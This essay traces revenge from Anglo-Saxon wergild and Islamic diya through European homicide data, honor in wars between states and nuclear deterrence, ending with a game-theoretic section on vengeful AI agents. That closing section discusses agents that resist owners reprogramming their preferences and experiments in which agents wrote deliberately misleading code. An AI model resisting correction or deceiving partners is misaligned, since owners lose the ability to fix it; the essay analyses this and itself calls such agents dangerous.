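Blood money is compensation paid to a victim's kin in place of revenge. In early England, every free man had a price, his wergild, that depended on his rank. In Wessex it was 200 shillings for an ordinary freeman and 1,200 for a nobleman. King Æthelberht of Kent, who ruled around 600, also set prices for injuries. The price of a big toe was 10 shillings, according to Publishers Weekly's *Eye for an Eye*, another review of Miller's book. Miller points out that a little finger was worth more than an index finger because it matters more for gripping.

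A fixed list of payments loses the advantage Miller sees in the lex talionis, since an offender can again take an eye and pay the official price. A rich man could also afford to kill a poor one. But a list saves two armed families from having to negotiate the payment for a death.

In Islamic law, blood money is called diya, and the traditional amount for a killing is 100 camels. When someone kills deliberately, the victim's heirs may demand his life, accept diya or forgive him. When he kills by accident, they may only take the payment or waive it. This rule protects people who kill by mistake, unlike feuds that ignore intent. But the heirs' right to forgive is dangerous when the killer belongs to the victim's family. Pakistan changed its law in 2016 because men who had killed female relatives in the name of honor were going free after the family forgave them.

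Blood money depends on the threat of revenge when no court enforces it. Suppose an offender would pay up to 60 to keep his hand, and the victim's family, given the danger of taking revenge, would accept anything above 20 to give it up. Any payment between 20 and 60 then leaves both sides better off than revenge would. But if the offender thinks there is only a one in four chance that the family will act, he will offer no more than 15, and they will refuse. The two sides can agree only if he puts the chance above one in three. Vengefulness is therefore useful to the family even if it always settles, and a mediator can prevent bloodshed by convincing the offender that the family is serious about revenge.

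### Taking the money without losing face

Accepting money is risky for a family that depends on its reputation. In the sagas, men sneer at those who would carry a dead kinsman in their purse. It is reasonable to suspect them of cowardice, because revenge is frightening and a coward has good reason to prefer the money. Miller thinks most people in revenge cultures would have liked to forget the matter, so their relatives had to shame them into acting. A neighbor who sees a family accept payment can't tell whether they are peaceable or afraid, and may decide he can safely steal their sheep.

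The way a settlement happens can remove the doubt. When the offender lets the victim's side name the price, as the merchants let Gudmund do, he admits in public that he has something to fear. Religion can also supply an honorable motive for settling. The Quran describes giving up retaliation as charity that atones for sins, so an heir who forgives can claim to be pious instead of timid.

The Kanun, the customary code of the northern Albanian highlands, provides for both revenge and mediation. The victim's family can grant a truce, or *besa*, while respected men or a priest ask it to make peace. If the family agrees, guarantors vouch for the settlement, and the two sides eat together in the killer's house. When the most important men in the district have begged the family to make peace, it does them a favor by agreeing. These men also become witnesses, so the killer's relatives will offend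 all of them if they break the peace.

In 1990 and 1991, the folklorist Anton Çetta and a group of students used this tradition to reconcile about a thousand feuds among Albanians in Kosovo. Many families forgave their enemies at open-air gatherings before huge crowds, and they generally took no money. They said they were giving up revenge for the sake of the nation, which was then in conflict with the Serbian government. Because so many families were forgiving their enemies for a widely admired cause, it was hard to mistake their forgiveness for fear.

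### What courts change

A judge who is neither the victim nor the offender has little reason to exaggerate the harm or play it down. When the state punishes a killer, his brothers have no enemy family to strike back at, and few of them would start a feud with the state. Courts can also give a widow with no sons justice that she could never have taken for herself. The prologue to Hammurabi's laws lists among his aims "that the strong might not oppress the weak." These benefits depend on the judge being impartial and the widow being able to get a hearing.

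Courts also remove much of the material advantage of having a temper. If attackers face the same punishment whoever the victim is, they have less reason to spare the vengeful and pick on the meek. People who take revenge still suffer the consequences, which now include prison.

A victim may still want revenge. Miller says that the state took away victims' right to revenge and promised to get even on their behalf. If it settles for less than they would have accepted, he thinks they are sacrificing for everyone else's peace.

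State punishment was slow to replace revenge and settlements between families. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) describes late medieval courts in continental Europe that helped families make peace treaties, which included payments to the victim's kin. In late 14th-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed to death another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honorable manslaughter," and Oechen paid a fine to the dead man's family and later lived a respectable life. During the 16th and 17th centuries, judges and rulers took over these cases and aimed to punish the killer rather than reconcile the families. England's royal courts had claimed all homicides much earlier. Axess' *A story of revenge and blood* reports that Japanese law let a murdered person's relatives take revenge until 1873.

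### The long fall in European homicide

Eisner collected about 390 estimates of homicide rates from more than 90 publications on Europe before national statistics began. The average was 32 killings a year per 100,000 people in the 13th and 14th centuries and 41 in the 15th. It then fell to 19 in the 16th century, 11 in the 17th and 3.2 in the 18th. In the 20th century it was 1.4. The timing varied by region:

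| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 56 |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 73 |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 18 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The early figures are rough, and most of the Italian ones before 1750 rest on fewer than five estimates. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) charts a later version of Eisner's series. It places each estimate at the midpoint of its period, which makes the early figures look more precise than they are.

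Still, the decline is too large to be an illusion. Early courts missed many killings, so the true fall may have been even steeper. In Amsterdam, perhaps as few as one in ten killings led to a suspect in court. Better medicine can't explain much of the decline. In 17th-century Castile, about 70 percent of victims died within a day. If modern doctors could have saved all the others, and victims elsewhere died as quickly, the century's average would drop from 11 to about 8, still more than twice the next century's rate.

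Eisner's numbers cover all homicides, with no separate series for revenge. But the killings that became rarer were mostly killings in public fights between men over insults and honor, and he links the overall decline to the disappearance of private revenge. By the end of the 19th century, more than half of killings in England and Sweden were within families.

It is harder to show that courts caused the fall in homicide. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that people learned self-control as states monopolized force and trade made people depend on one another. If state force were the main cause, homicide should have fallen first where states had the most force. Eisner points out that homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which never had a strong central government, and in England, which had few armed men to enforce the law. Italian cities had as many as one policeman for every 145 people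 but stayed violent for centuries.

### Gold rushes and Mounties

The American frontier offers a better test because the state arrived at different times in otherwise similar places. Couttenier, Grosjean and Sangnier, in *The Wild West Is Wild* (2017), used the dates of about 17,500 mineral discoveries. Some prospectors struck gold or silver before the area belonged to an organized county in a state, and others afterwards. Miners without a sheriff had to defend their claims themselves. The researchers argue that whether the discovery or the county came first was largely chance, since prospectors searched everywhere and the government expanded for unrelated reasons.

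Couttenier and colleagues first looked at homicides in 63 counties between 1790 and 1900. The five counties with early discoveries averaged 24 homicides per 100,000 people, compared with 10 in counties where all the discoveries came later and 7 in counties with no minerals. The researchers estimate that further discoveries went with a rise in homicide of only about a third in those five counties, and with a fall in other mining counties. The rise of almost 100 percent that they report is relative to those other mining counties, and even that difference is barely significant. There are no homicide rates from the lawless period itself, because nobody took a census until a county existed.

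The modern evidence covers all 3,108 counties in the contiguous United States. Among counties in the same state, those with more early discoveries had more murders and assaults in 2000, and later discoveries made no difference. Early discoveries had hardly any effect on property or drug crime. The effect on violence is small, but the effects of education and income are only slightly larger. One standard deviation more early discoveries goes with about 4 percent of a standard deviation more violent crime, compared with about 5 percent each for education and income. Most of these violent crimes are assaults, and there is no evidence of how many were revenge.

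The economist Pascual Restrepo studied a similar case in Canada, using prairie settlements founded between 1890 and 1920. Past Speaks' *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace in the Canadian Prairies* (2015) reproduces his abstract. As Andrew Duffy reported in the *Ottawa Citizen*, violent crime is still much higher in communities founded far from a Mountie fort. Restrepo also examined 737 hockey players from the prairies and found that those born in such places spent more time in the penalty box. Players from both kinds of town face the same referees, so today's policing probably doesn't explain the difference. But people who chose to settle far from the police may have been different to begin with.

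These studies suggest that law prevents a habit of violence from forming, but they don't show that it can break one. Bérard makes this point in *Once upon a time in the Wild West* about the American results, which concern institutions in place before violence became normal. It is harder for a new court to stop a feud that is already under way.

### Courts that people do not trust

States also create violence. *Colonial Origins of Insecurity* (Grasse 2022) compares Brazilian municipalities on either side of the Treaty of Tordesillas line, which divided Spanish and Portuguese claims. The colonial state had a stronger presence on the eastern side, which also had more slavery in 1872. Today the eastern municipalities spend more on security, but they have higher homicide rates and their police kill more civilians. Grasse blames a lasting alliance between the security forces and the economic elite.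 When the police exist to control a group of people, those people can't rely on the police for justice and still need some other protection.

Courts can become part of a feud. *Violence and Local State Formation* examines 60 years of court records from Clay County, Kentucky, the site of one of America's most famous feuds. The violence there grew up alongside the local government rather than substituting for the legal system, and people in the county also fought one another in court. If one family's allies hold the office of judge or sheriff, the other family will see a conviction as another attack.

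This may explain why state force predicts the European decline in homicide so poorly. A verdict ends a quarrel only if the losing side accepts it. Eisner concludes that homicide fell with trust in the state more than with its power to coerce. He quotes the historian Randolph Roth, who found that homicide in colonial New England dropped as the colonists united against Native Americans, the French and their own Catholic king, without stronger courts or better policing. In *Government Legitimacy, Social Solidarity, and American Homicide in Historical Perspective*, Roth (2024) extends the argument to the present, including the rise in American homicide that began in 2015. Lower homicide could also increase trust, since people have more reason to trust a government that keeps them safe.

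Experiments can separate cause from effect better, but they are rare. Cooper (2018), in *State Capacity and Gender Inequality*, randomly assigned permanent police officers to 17 villages in a remote part of Papua New Guinea that was recovering from a war, and left 22 others without any. After more than eight months, he interviewed 1,383 people. He was studying inequality between men and women, not revenge killing, so the experiment bears mainly on whether courts and police help the weaker side. Cooper found that when police enforce the law more equally, they can strengthen customary ways of settling disputes rather than displace them, as many people expect the state to do. That makes sense if village mediators, like Gudmund, need a threat to back them up, and a police officer can take the place of a threat to cut off someone's hand.

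## Honor, status and revenge as causes of war between states

States, like herders who live days from the nearest sheriff, often cannot rely on a higher authority to punish those who harm them. The International Court of Justice can rule against a state but cannot make it comply. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbors and supporting rebels there. The United States then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. An injured state therefore often has to choose between retaliating and letting the matter pass.

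Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1785 that "an insult unpunished is the parent of many others." As president, he refused to go on paying the Barbary states of North Africa to leave American ships alone, and sent a naval force instead. The same reasoning could lead a herder to fight over one stolen sheep, because letting the theft go unpunished would invite more.

### Resolve, standing and revenge

Jefferson wanted what political scientists call a reputation for resolve, meaning a reputation for not backing down in a certain class of disputes. Such a reputation is most valuable to a government that expects many more challenges. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, cite Barbara Walter's finding that governments have more reason to resist separatists when many other regions might want to leave too. Suppose a government loses 2 units for each region that leaves,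 and 5 units if it fights a war that keeps the first region and deters the others. If all the regions would leave without a war, the government should give way when there are one or two in total and fight when there are three or more.

A state may also fight for standing, its place in a ranking that determines who defers to whom. Quarrels over standing are hard to settle by compromise because only one state can be first, whereas several can be known for resolve. Such quarrels are likely when the ranking is unclear or when a state thinks it deserves more deference than it gets.

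A government takes revenge on a particular state for something that state did. It may attack even if it expects no further trouble from that state or any other.

A state can fight the same war for honor, status and revenge. Dafoe and colleagues think it is largely futile to argue about whether leaders value reputation and status for their own sake or for what they bring, since anger and honor may be what makes a threat credible. They are right that an angry leader isn't necessarily foolish. But the motives still predict different behavior, because only revenge gives a government a reason to fight when nobody will draw any conclusion from the war.

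The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues in E-International Relations' *Why Nations Fight* that people project their own need for esteem onto their country, and feel better about themselves when it wins. In a war, soldiers and civilians bear most of the harm from taking revenge, so a leader may find revenge worthwhile even when his country would be better off without it.

Voters can also punish a leader for backing down. James Fearon, another political scientist, called this a domestic audience cost. Like the house buyer's bet, it makes a threat harder to abandon. Survey experiments have found that people disapprove of leaders who back down. But Dafoe and colleagues report that fewer than 17 percent of the disputes in two widely used datasets contain an explicit threat to coerce the other side. Case studies also suggest that the public cares less about whether a leader keeps his word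 than about the policy itself and the nation's honor. If so, an insult may leave a leader unable to back down even if he made no threat.

### Honor as a matter of what others believe

In *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999), Barry O'Neill uses game theory to analyze honor, face, insults and apologies between states. Much of his analysis concerns beliefs about other people's beliefs. He defines prestige, for example, as a situation in which everyone thinks that everyone thinks a state has some good quality. A state could therefore keep its prestige even if every government privately doubted that it had the quality, as long as each assumed that the others still believed it did. This is why a humiliation does much more damage when each witness knows that others saw it too.

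Honor also ties several reputations together. In many cultures, someone who turns out to be a coward is also considered less honest and loyal. A promise or threat made on one's honor therefore puts more at stake than a reputation for courage.

A challenge can create the stake that two states then fight over. In a made-up case, two states each value an islet at 1, and a war would do each of them damage worth 4, so neither would fight for the islet alone. Now one publicly demands that the other hand it over. Whoever backs down will lose honor worth 5, but losing a war brings no dishonor. The owner would lose 6 by yielding and at most 5 by fighting, and the challenger would lose 5 by withdrawing the demand and at most 4 by fighting, so both now prefer war. If they had foreseen this, the challenger would not have made the demand, so honor can also keep the peace. Honor fails to do so when one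 state doesn't realize that the other will take a demand as a challenge.

Honor also makes conflicts harder to settle by negotiation. O'Neill (2003) explains in *Mediating National Honour* that someone who offers a concession in ordinary bargaining loses nothing if no agreement follows, but when honor is at stake, the offer itself reveals a willingness to compromise over honor. A mediator can suggest terms that both sides would accept but neither would propose. The respected men who beg an Albanian family to make peace play the same role in a feud.

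### The Ems telegram

In July 1870, France learned that Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of the Prussian king, was a candidate for the vacant Spanish throne. France protested, and on July 12 Leopold's family withdrew his name. The French government had what it wanted, but it told its ambassador to obtain a promise from King Wilhelm that he would never support the candidacy again. The ambassador approached Wilhelm the next morning on the promenade in the spa town of Ems. Wilhelm refused, and later sent an aide to tell the ambassador he had nothing more to say.

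One of the king's officials telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, and gave him permission to publish it. Bismarck shortened it so that the king seemed to have answered an impertinent demand by refusing to see the ambassador again. In his memoirs, he recalled telling his dinner guests that the shortened version would have the effect of a red rag on the French bull. Newspapers printed it that evening. Crowds in Paris called for war, and France declared it on July 19. About six weeks later, German troops captured the French emperor.

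Leopold had already withdrawn by the time the telegram was published, so it left the material dispute unchanged. But it told people across Europe about a refusal that only a few diplomats had known of, and readers knew that others had read about it too. The telegram offended the French and also the Germans, who thought the ambassador had been rude to their king.

Bismarck wanted France to retaliate because the south German states had defensive alliances with Prussia and were more likely to fight beside it if France attacked first. Insulting France would not have served this purpose if its government had been known to let insults pass. In this case, France's readiness to defend its honor encouraged the kind of provocation it was supposed to deter.

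Bismarck probably exaggerates the telegram's effect in his memoirs. The French foreign minister had already threatened war in parliament on July 6, and France demanded a guarantee in an attempt to win a public victory over Prussia. France might have gone to war even if the refusal had been more polite.

Nations don't always act on their desire for revenge. After France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine in the Franco-Prussian War, many French people wanted them back. Bismarck expected a war of revenge and spent much of the next two decades trying to keep France without allies. But France didn't start one, and in 1914 Germany declared war on France.

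### How common these motives are

In his 2010 book *Why Nations Fight*, Lebow examined why the initiators of 94 wars between states since 1648 had gone to war. Each war involved at least one great power or state trying to become one. Allowing for more than one motive per war, he judged that standing was a motive in 62 wars, security in 19, revenge in 11 and material interest in eight.

These figures depend heavily on Lebow's judgment. A king who seizes a province may gain safety, taxes and standing together, and a war to win back a lost province could count as revenge, standing or interest. The count also leaves out periods of peace. If nearly all great powers want more standing nearly all the time, that desire will be present at the start of most wars without explaining why they broke out when they did.

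Jonathan Renshon dealt with this second problem by comparing states that should feel slighted with states that shouldn't. He estimated each state's standing from the diplomats other states sent it, giving more weight to those from important countries. Dafoe and colleagues give the example that a British diplomat was a greater sign of status in 1817 than a Swedish one. Renshon then compared each state's standing with its power. A state has a status deficit if it gets less recognition than similar states get for the same power. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), he reports that states with larger deficits were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes, and that starting and winning conflicts tended to raise a state's standing.

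This is better evidence than a count of motives, but governments may send a country few ambassadors because they already consider it dangerous. The country would then have both a status deficit and a tendency to start fights, without the first causing the second. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that states may no longer judge the status they deserve by their material power.

Rachel Stein's *War and Revenge* (2015) tested whether more vengeful democracies are more likely to initiate the use of force. She reasoned that democracies that keep the death penalty probably have more citizens who believe in revenge, and that leaders can win these citizens' support for a war by describing it as punishment. Democracies with the death penalty were more likely to initiate force. The death penalty is a rough measure of vengefulness, since countries that keep it differ from other countries in many ways.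 Even if Stein is right, her finding does not show how often other countries attack vengeful ones.

### Presidents from the South

The culture of honor in the American South provides another test of whether honor affects war. *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey 2016) compares military disputes under presidents raised in the South with those under other presidents. Because all the presidents led the same country, this method avoids many of the differences that confound comparisons between states.

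ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force* describes data on 36 presidents and 215 disputes between the United States and one other country from 1816 to 2010, all involving the threat, display or use of force. Eleven presidents, from James Madison to George W. Bush, counted as Southern. Each was either born and raised in the South, or was born or raised there and made his earlier political career there.

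Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force and lasted twice as long on average. They were also three times as likely to end in an American victory.

Disputes under one president aren't independent, so the number of presidents matters more than the number of disputes. Dafoe and Caughey therefore shuffled the labels "Southern" and "non-Southern" among presidents at random, and checked how often the shuffled labels produced differences as large as the real ones. In an earlier version of the analysis, with 192 disputes up to 2001, this happened about 3 percent of the time when they combined the results for force, duration and outcome. The evidence from duration alone was weaker, at 8 percent.

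They also matched each Southern president to a similar non-Southerner, based on when he took office, how powerful the country was and how much recent experience of war it had. Some versions also matched on party, time in office, the economy and military service. The results mostly held up, but there are too few presidents for close matches. In the earlier version's fullest comparison, only seven non-Southerners were matched to all eleven Southerners. Martin Van Buren was the match for Madison, Monroe and Polk, and John F. Kennedy was the match for both Lyndon Johnson and Jimmy Carter. If Van Buren or Kennedy was unusual, more than one pair would be misleading.

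Some other explanations fit the data poorly. Southern and non-Southern presidents both averaged about 1.6 disputes a year, whereas Southerners would probably have had more if they simply liked fighting. Southern presidents were also no more likely to have disputes with non-white opponents, which counts against racism as the explanation.

The equal number of disputes is harder to interpret as evidence about deterrence. If foreign governments knew that Southerners were slow to back down, they should have challenged them less. Perhaps they did, and Southern presidents offset this by starting more disputes themselves. Or perhaps foreign governments paid no attention to where a president grew up. The victories suggest that a concern for honor helps once a dispute has begun, but winning a longer and more violent dispute may not be worth the added deaths and destruction. Johnson, who thought that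 abandoning South Vietnam would dishonor America's commitments to dozens of other allies, sent in more troops and still didn't win.

### Whether anyone remembers who backed down

Johnson assumed that other governments would judge America's resolve elsewhere by what it did in Vietnam. Jonathan Mercer challenged this kind of assumption in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He argued that people attribute behavior they dislike to someone's character and behavior they like to circumstances. If an adversary stands firm, we decide that he is stubborn, but if he backs down, we decide that he had no choice and expect him to be just as stubborn next time. On this view, a state can hardly get a reputation for weakness among its enemies, so it has little reason to fight to avoid one.

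In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined how leaders judged their opponents in the crises before the Second World War and in the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. He found that they considered the other side's military power and its interest in the dispute, and hardly ever its behavior in earlier crises. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but Western officials kept taking his threats seriously. Press concluded that countries that fought to build a reputation for resolve had wasted lives and money.

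Dafoe and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, officials don't spend meetings telling one another what they all know, so a well-known reputation may leave little trace in the records. Second, leaders choose when to back down. Suppose that backing down would badly damage a state's reputation in five of ten crises and do no harm in the other five, and that its leaders stand firm in the first five and give way in the rest. A historian who studied what happened after each retreat would find no damage, even though the leaders had been right to worry.

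Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied to sceptics about reputation in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They argued that reputation has much of its effect before a crisis starts, when a government is deciding whether to challenge another state, so studies of crises alone miss the challenges that never happened. In their statistical analysis, states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new ones. This may partly reflect lasting weakness, since a state that gives way because it is weak will be just as tempting a target the following year. Controlling for military power helps, but it can't account for everything a rival government knows.

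The disagreement is narrower than it first seems. Press's evidence is strongest against the idea that one retreat ruins a country's credibility everywhere. A retreat should do less harm if nobody thought the state was committed. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of islands that both Japan and China claim. Staying out of a conflict over them would damage America's reputation if other countries believe it has promised to defend them, but would do little harm otherwise.

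Reputations may also belong to leaders more than to countries. Dafoe and colleagues expect this where one person controls foreign policy, as in many dictatorships. A change of leader could then repair a damaged reputation, but rivals would also have reason to test the new leader, who would in turn have reason to be especially tough.

### Revenge after a nuclear attack

A threat of nuclear retaliation has the same weakness as the sheep owner's threat in the first section, because firing back will not save anyone once an enemy has destroyed a country's cities.

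In "Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It" (2017), Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi argue that the human desire for revenge solves this problem. In their account, attackers expect survivors to retaliate, whether or not it would be useful, because they would want to do the same in the survivors' place.

If nuclear retaliation would do an attacker 100 times as much harm as he could gain by attacking, any chance of it above 1 percent is enough to deter him. Vengefulness may therefore be sufficient for nuclear deterrence but not necessary, since standing orders or confusion could also create that chance.

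An enemy may have little evidence of whether a state would retaliate. In Britain, every new prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. An enemy therefore can't distinguish a prime minister who has secretly ordered the commanders not to retaliate from one who has ordered them to, because nobody will discover the bluff unless deterrence has already failed.

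Revenge is probably less dependable when the victim is an ally. During the Cold War, the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe, although carrying out the threat might have led to the destruction of American cities. People in Crockett's experiment punished less severely when someone else was the victim. If national leaders react the same way, anger supports a promise to avenge Paris less than it supports a promise to avenge New York.

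A state that relies on revenge can wait until it knows that an attack is real, which is an advantage over firing as soon as a warning arrives. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated the report as a false alarm. Waiting is safe only if some of the state's weapons will survive an attack, which is the main reason for putting nuclear weapons on submarines.

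Nuclear-armed states still face pressure to answer smaller injuries. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck nine sites. It called the strikes Operation Sindoor, after the red powder that many married Hindu women wear, in reference to the women widowed by the Pahalgam attack. India described the strikes as measured and said it had avoided military targets. Pakistan retaliated anyway, and the two nuclear powers attacked each other with drones and missiles until they agreed to a ceasefire on May 10. Both governments then claimed victory, which let each of them stop without admitting it had left an injury unanswered.

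## Whether AI agents would gain from a vengeful disposition

A vengeful disposition deters only if other people can see it and its owner can't easily switch it off. A human temper is hard to switch off but also hard to see. An AI agent (software that pursues goals on someone's behalf, such as negotiating a purchase) may have a disposition that is easy to see but also easy to switch off. For example, an enemy cannot read the letters in a British submarine's safe that tell the commander whether to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If a computer program made that decision, the government could publish it so that anyone could check in advance what it would do, but the government could also replace the program soon afterwards.

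### If others could see exactly how vengeful an agent is

In the trust game with revenge, Player 2 misjudged Player 1 10 percent of the time. Suppose instead that Player 1 is an AI agent and that Player 2 can inspect it and never misjudges it. Revenge still costs the agent 0.5 for each unit of harm it inflicts, and both players still do the opposite of what they intended 5 percent of the time. The formulas of Friedman and Singh then give these average payoffs:

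| Agent's vengefulness (*v*) | What Player 2 tries to do | Agent's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Betray | −0.045 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | Betray | −0.057 | 0.07 |
| Just above 0.5 | Cooperate | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Cooperate | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 0.76 | 0.81 |

When others can inspect an agent's disposition perfectly, the agent does best with just enough vengefulness to deter betrayal. At that level, 0.5, it gives up 0.5 to take 1 from its betrayer, which is exactly what the betrayer gained. A more vengeful agent is treated no better and loses more after every accident. The best level of revenge here is mild, because a betrayal leaves the agent 2 worse off than cooperation would have, and it takes only half of what an eye for an eye would allow.

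Vengeful agents also don't have to be common to do well. One among a million meek agents would earn 0.83 from the start, because Player 2 could recognize it. In the earlier example, a quarter of the population stayed meek and did well because Player 2s sometimes mistook them for vengeful people. Perfect inspection rules out such mistakes, so meek agents lose this protection and mimics fail. Small increases in vengefulness still don't help, since an agent with *v* = 0.25 does worse than a meek one, but a programmer can raise *v* from 0 to 0.5 in a single edit.

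This calculation goes beyond what Friedman and Singh proved. Their main result assumes some misperception remains and holds only if Player 2s are not too perceptive. The calculation also assumes that every betrayer would gain the same amount. Suppose that in one encounter in ten, Player 2 would gain 3 by betraying the agent instead of 1. An agent with *v* = 0.5 that recognizes these encounters and tries to avoid them averages 0.74. One with *v* = 1.5 deters everyone and averages 0.78. An agent that adjusts its revenge to the size of the temptation does better than either, averaging 0.83.

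### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed such games in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Levine explains them in *Math for AI Safety* (2026) using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

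The simplest solution is a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and nobody can exploit them. But CliqueBot defects against a program that does the same thing if its code has one extra space.

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, however that program is written. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each has to prove something about a program that is searching for a proof about it. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, then it can prove S. Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate." If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too,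 which makes S true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and both FairBots cooperate.

Another kind of program runs the other player's code to determine its move, which doesn't require Löb's theorem. It occasionally acts without running the code, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

FairBot isn't vengeful, since it does better by defecting against an uncooperative program than by cooperating with it. In the trust game, too, programs that can read each other may not need revenge. If Player 2 is also software, it can submit a program that cooperates with anyone who trusts it. Player 1 can read that program and trust it without threatening revenge. Player 1 then averages 0.855 and Player 2 about 1.00, compared with 0.83 and 0.95 when Player 1 relies on the mildest effective revenge. Player 2 has good reason to bind itself, because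 otherwise a meek Player 1 will try to stay out. Schelling's problem was that a promise didn't change what Player 2 would want to do when his turn came. Here, the program that Player 1 has read makes Player 2's move.

A threat is more useful when only one side is readable, as when an AI agent deals with a person or with a company that keeps its software secret. Even then, the agent could follow a rule instead of having a vengeful preference, such as "if this buyer betrays me, spend 0.5 to take 1 from him, once." With this rule, the agent earns 0.83 in the trust game, the same as it would with an equally strong taste for revenge.

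### Betrayals that nobody foresaw

Outside the trust game, there are many ways to cheat. An AI purchasing agent might have a rule for punishing suppliers who deliver late, but no rule for one who delivers on time and substitutes a cheaper part. A supplier who can read the agent's rules can find that gap. An agent with a general disposition to punish cheating would punish the substitution too.

But an agent with a general disposition has to judge whether it has been betrayed, and it will sometimes retaliate against honest partners. This weakens deterrence, because partners then have less to gain by being honest. Suppose the agent mistakes one honest deal in five for a betrayal. If it inflicts a loss of *h* each time it retaliates, Player 2 expects 1 − 0.2*h* from cooperating and 2 − *h* from betraying, so *h* has to exceed 1.25 instead of 1 to deter betrayal. The agent also retaliates far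 more often, and its average payoff falls from 0.83 to 0.71.

An alternative is an agent that follows a list of rules and never misapplies them. When Player 2 has found a way to cheat that isn't on the list, this agent trusts him, is betrayed and does nothing. It averages −0.855 in such encounters. The general disposition is therefore better if Player 2 has an unlisted way to cheat in more than about 7 percent of encounters. That threshold would be lower if the disposition misfired less often. This is the strongest argument for giving an AI agent something like a temper, though the agent's owner could also keep adding rules to the list.

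### How much of an AI system others can read

Most current AI agents run on neural networks, whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent would learn very little from being given another agent's numbers. Levine adds that even the engineers who build these systems often can't follow their reasoning, except by reading the text the systems produce while working on a problem.

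Ordinary code is easier to read, but no general method can determine what every program will do. Lin and colleagues propose that agents write their strategies as code and that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, interpret it approximately.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict a program's behavior from its code. They collected 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and names that hinted at the program's behavior, and 84 percent after they scrambled every name in the code.

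With an error rate of 12 percent in the trust game, a vengeful agent with *v* = 2 would average 0.35 instead of 0.76 when vengeful agents are rare. The test also covered only how programs treat an opponent who never defects. Recognizing vengefulness means predicting what a program does after a betrayal, which could be harder.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of AI agents write programs to play against each other and rewrite them between rounds. They told some agents to deceive their opponents when it helped, including by writing misleading code. These agents didn't do substantially better than their opponents. This is mildly encouraging about mimics, but every agent ran on the same model, so the deceivers had no advantage in skill.

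Imperfect inspection can still change behavior. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies eight simple programs that receive only a probabilistic impression of their opponent. A program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with. The paper measures transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the impression removes.

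When programs required 80 percent confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 or lower for programs that required only 50 percent confidence, and full transparency for those that required certainty. These sharp thresholds assume one answer to an unsolved question about the length of proofs. Under the other answer, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but without a single threshold. The programs withhold cooperation and don't take costly revenge, so the exact thresholds are weak evidence about vengeance. But they suggest that a partly readable disposition could have a large effect, or none if it is slightly less readable than necessary.

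### Whether the disposition would still be there

After a betrayal, the agent has a payoff of −1, and retaliating would lower it to −1.5. If the agent keeps its rule about revenge only because deterrence raises its payoff, it now has a reason to delete the rule, which people can't do with their tempers. A Player 2 who foresees the deletion will betray the agent.

An agent that wants revenge for its own sake may resist losing that desire. If it judges a change to itself by what it wants now, it will reject one that lets its betrayer go unpunished. It wouldn't have the same reason to keep a rule of retaliation that only served some other goal.

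However, the agent's owner may not share its preference for revenge, and the owner bears the loss when it retaliates. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that people will try to reprogram their agents' preferences, and the question of whether the agents will allow it. An agent that could stop its owner from doing so would make more credible threats, but it would also be dangerous to own, because the owner could not correct it when it was wrong about who had cheated.

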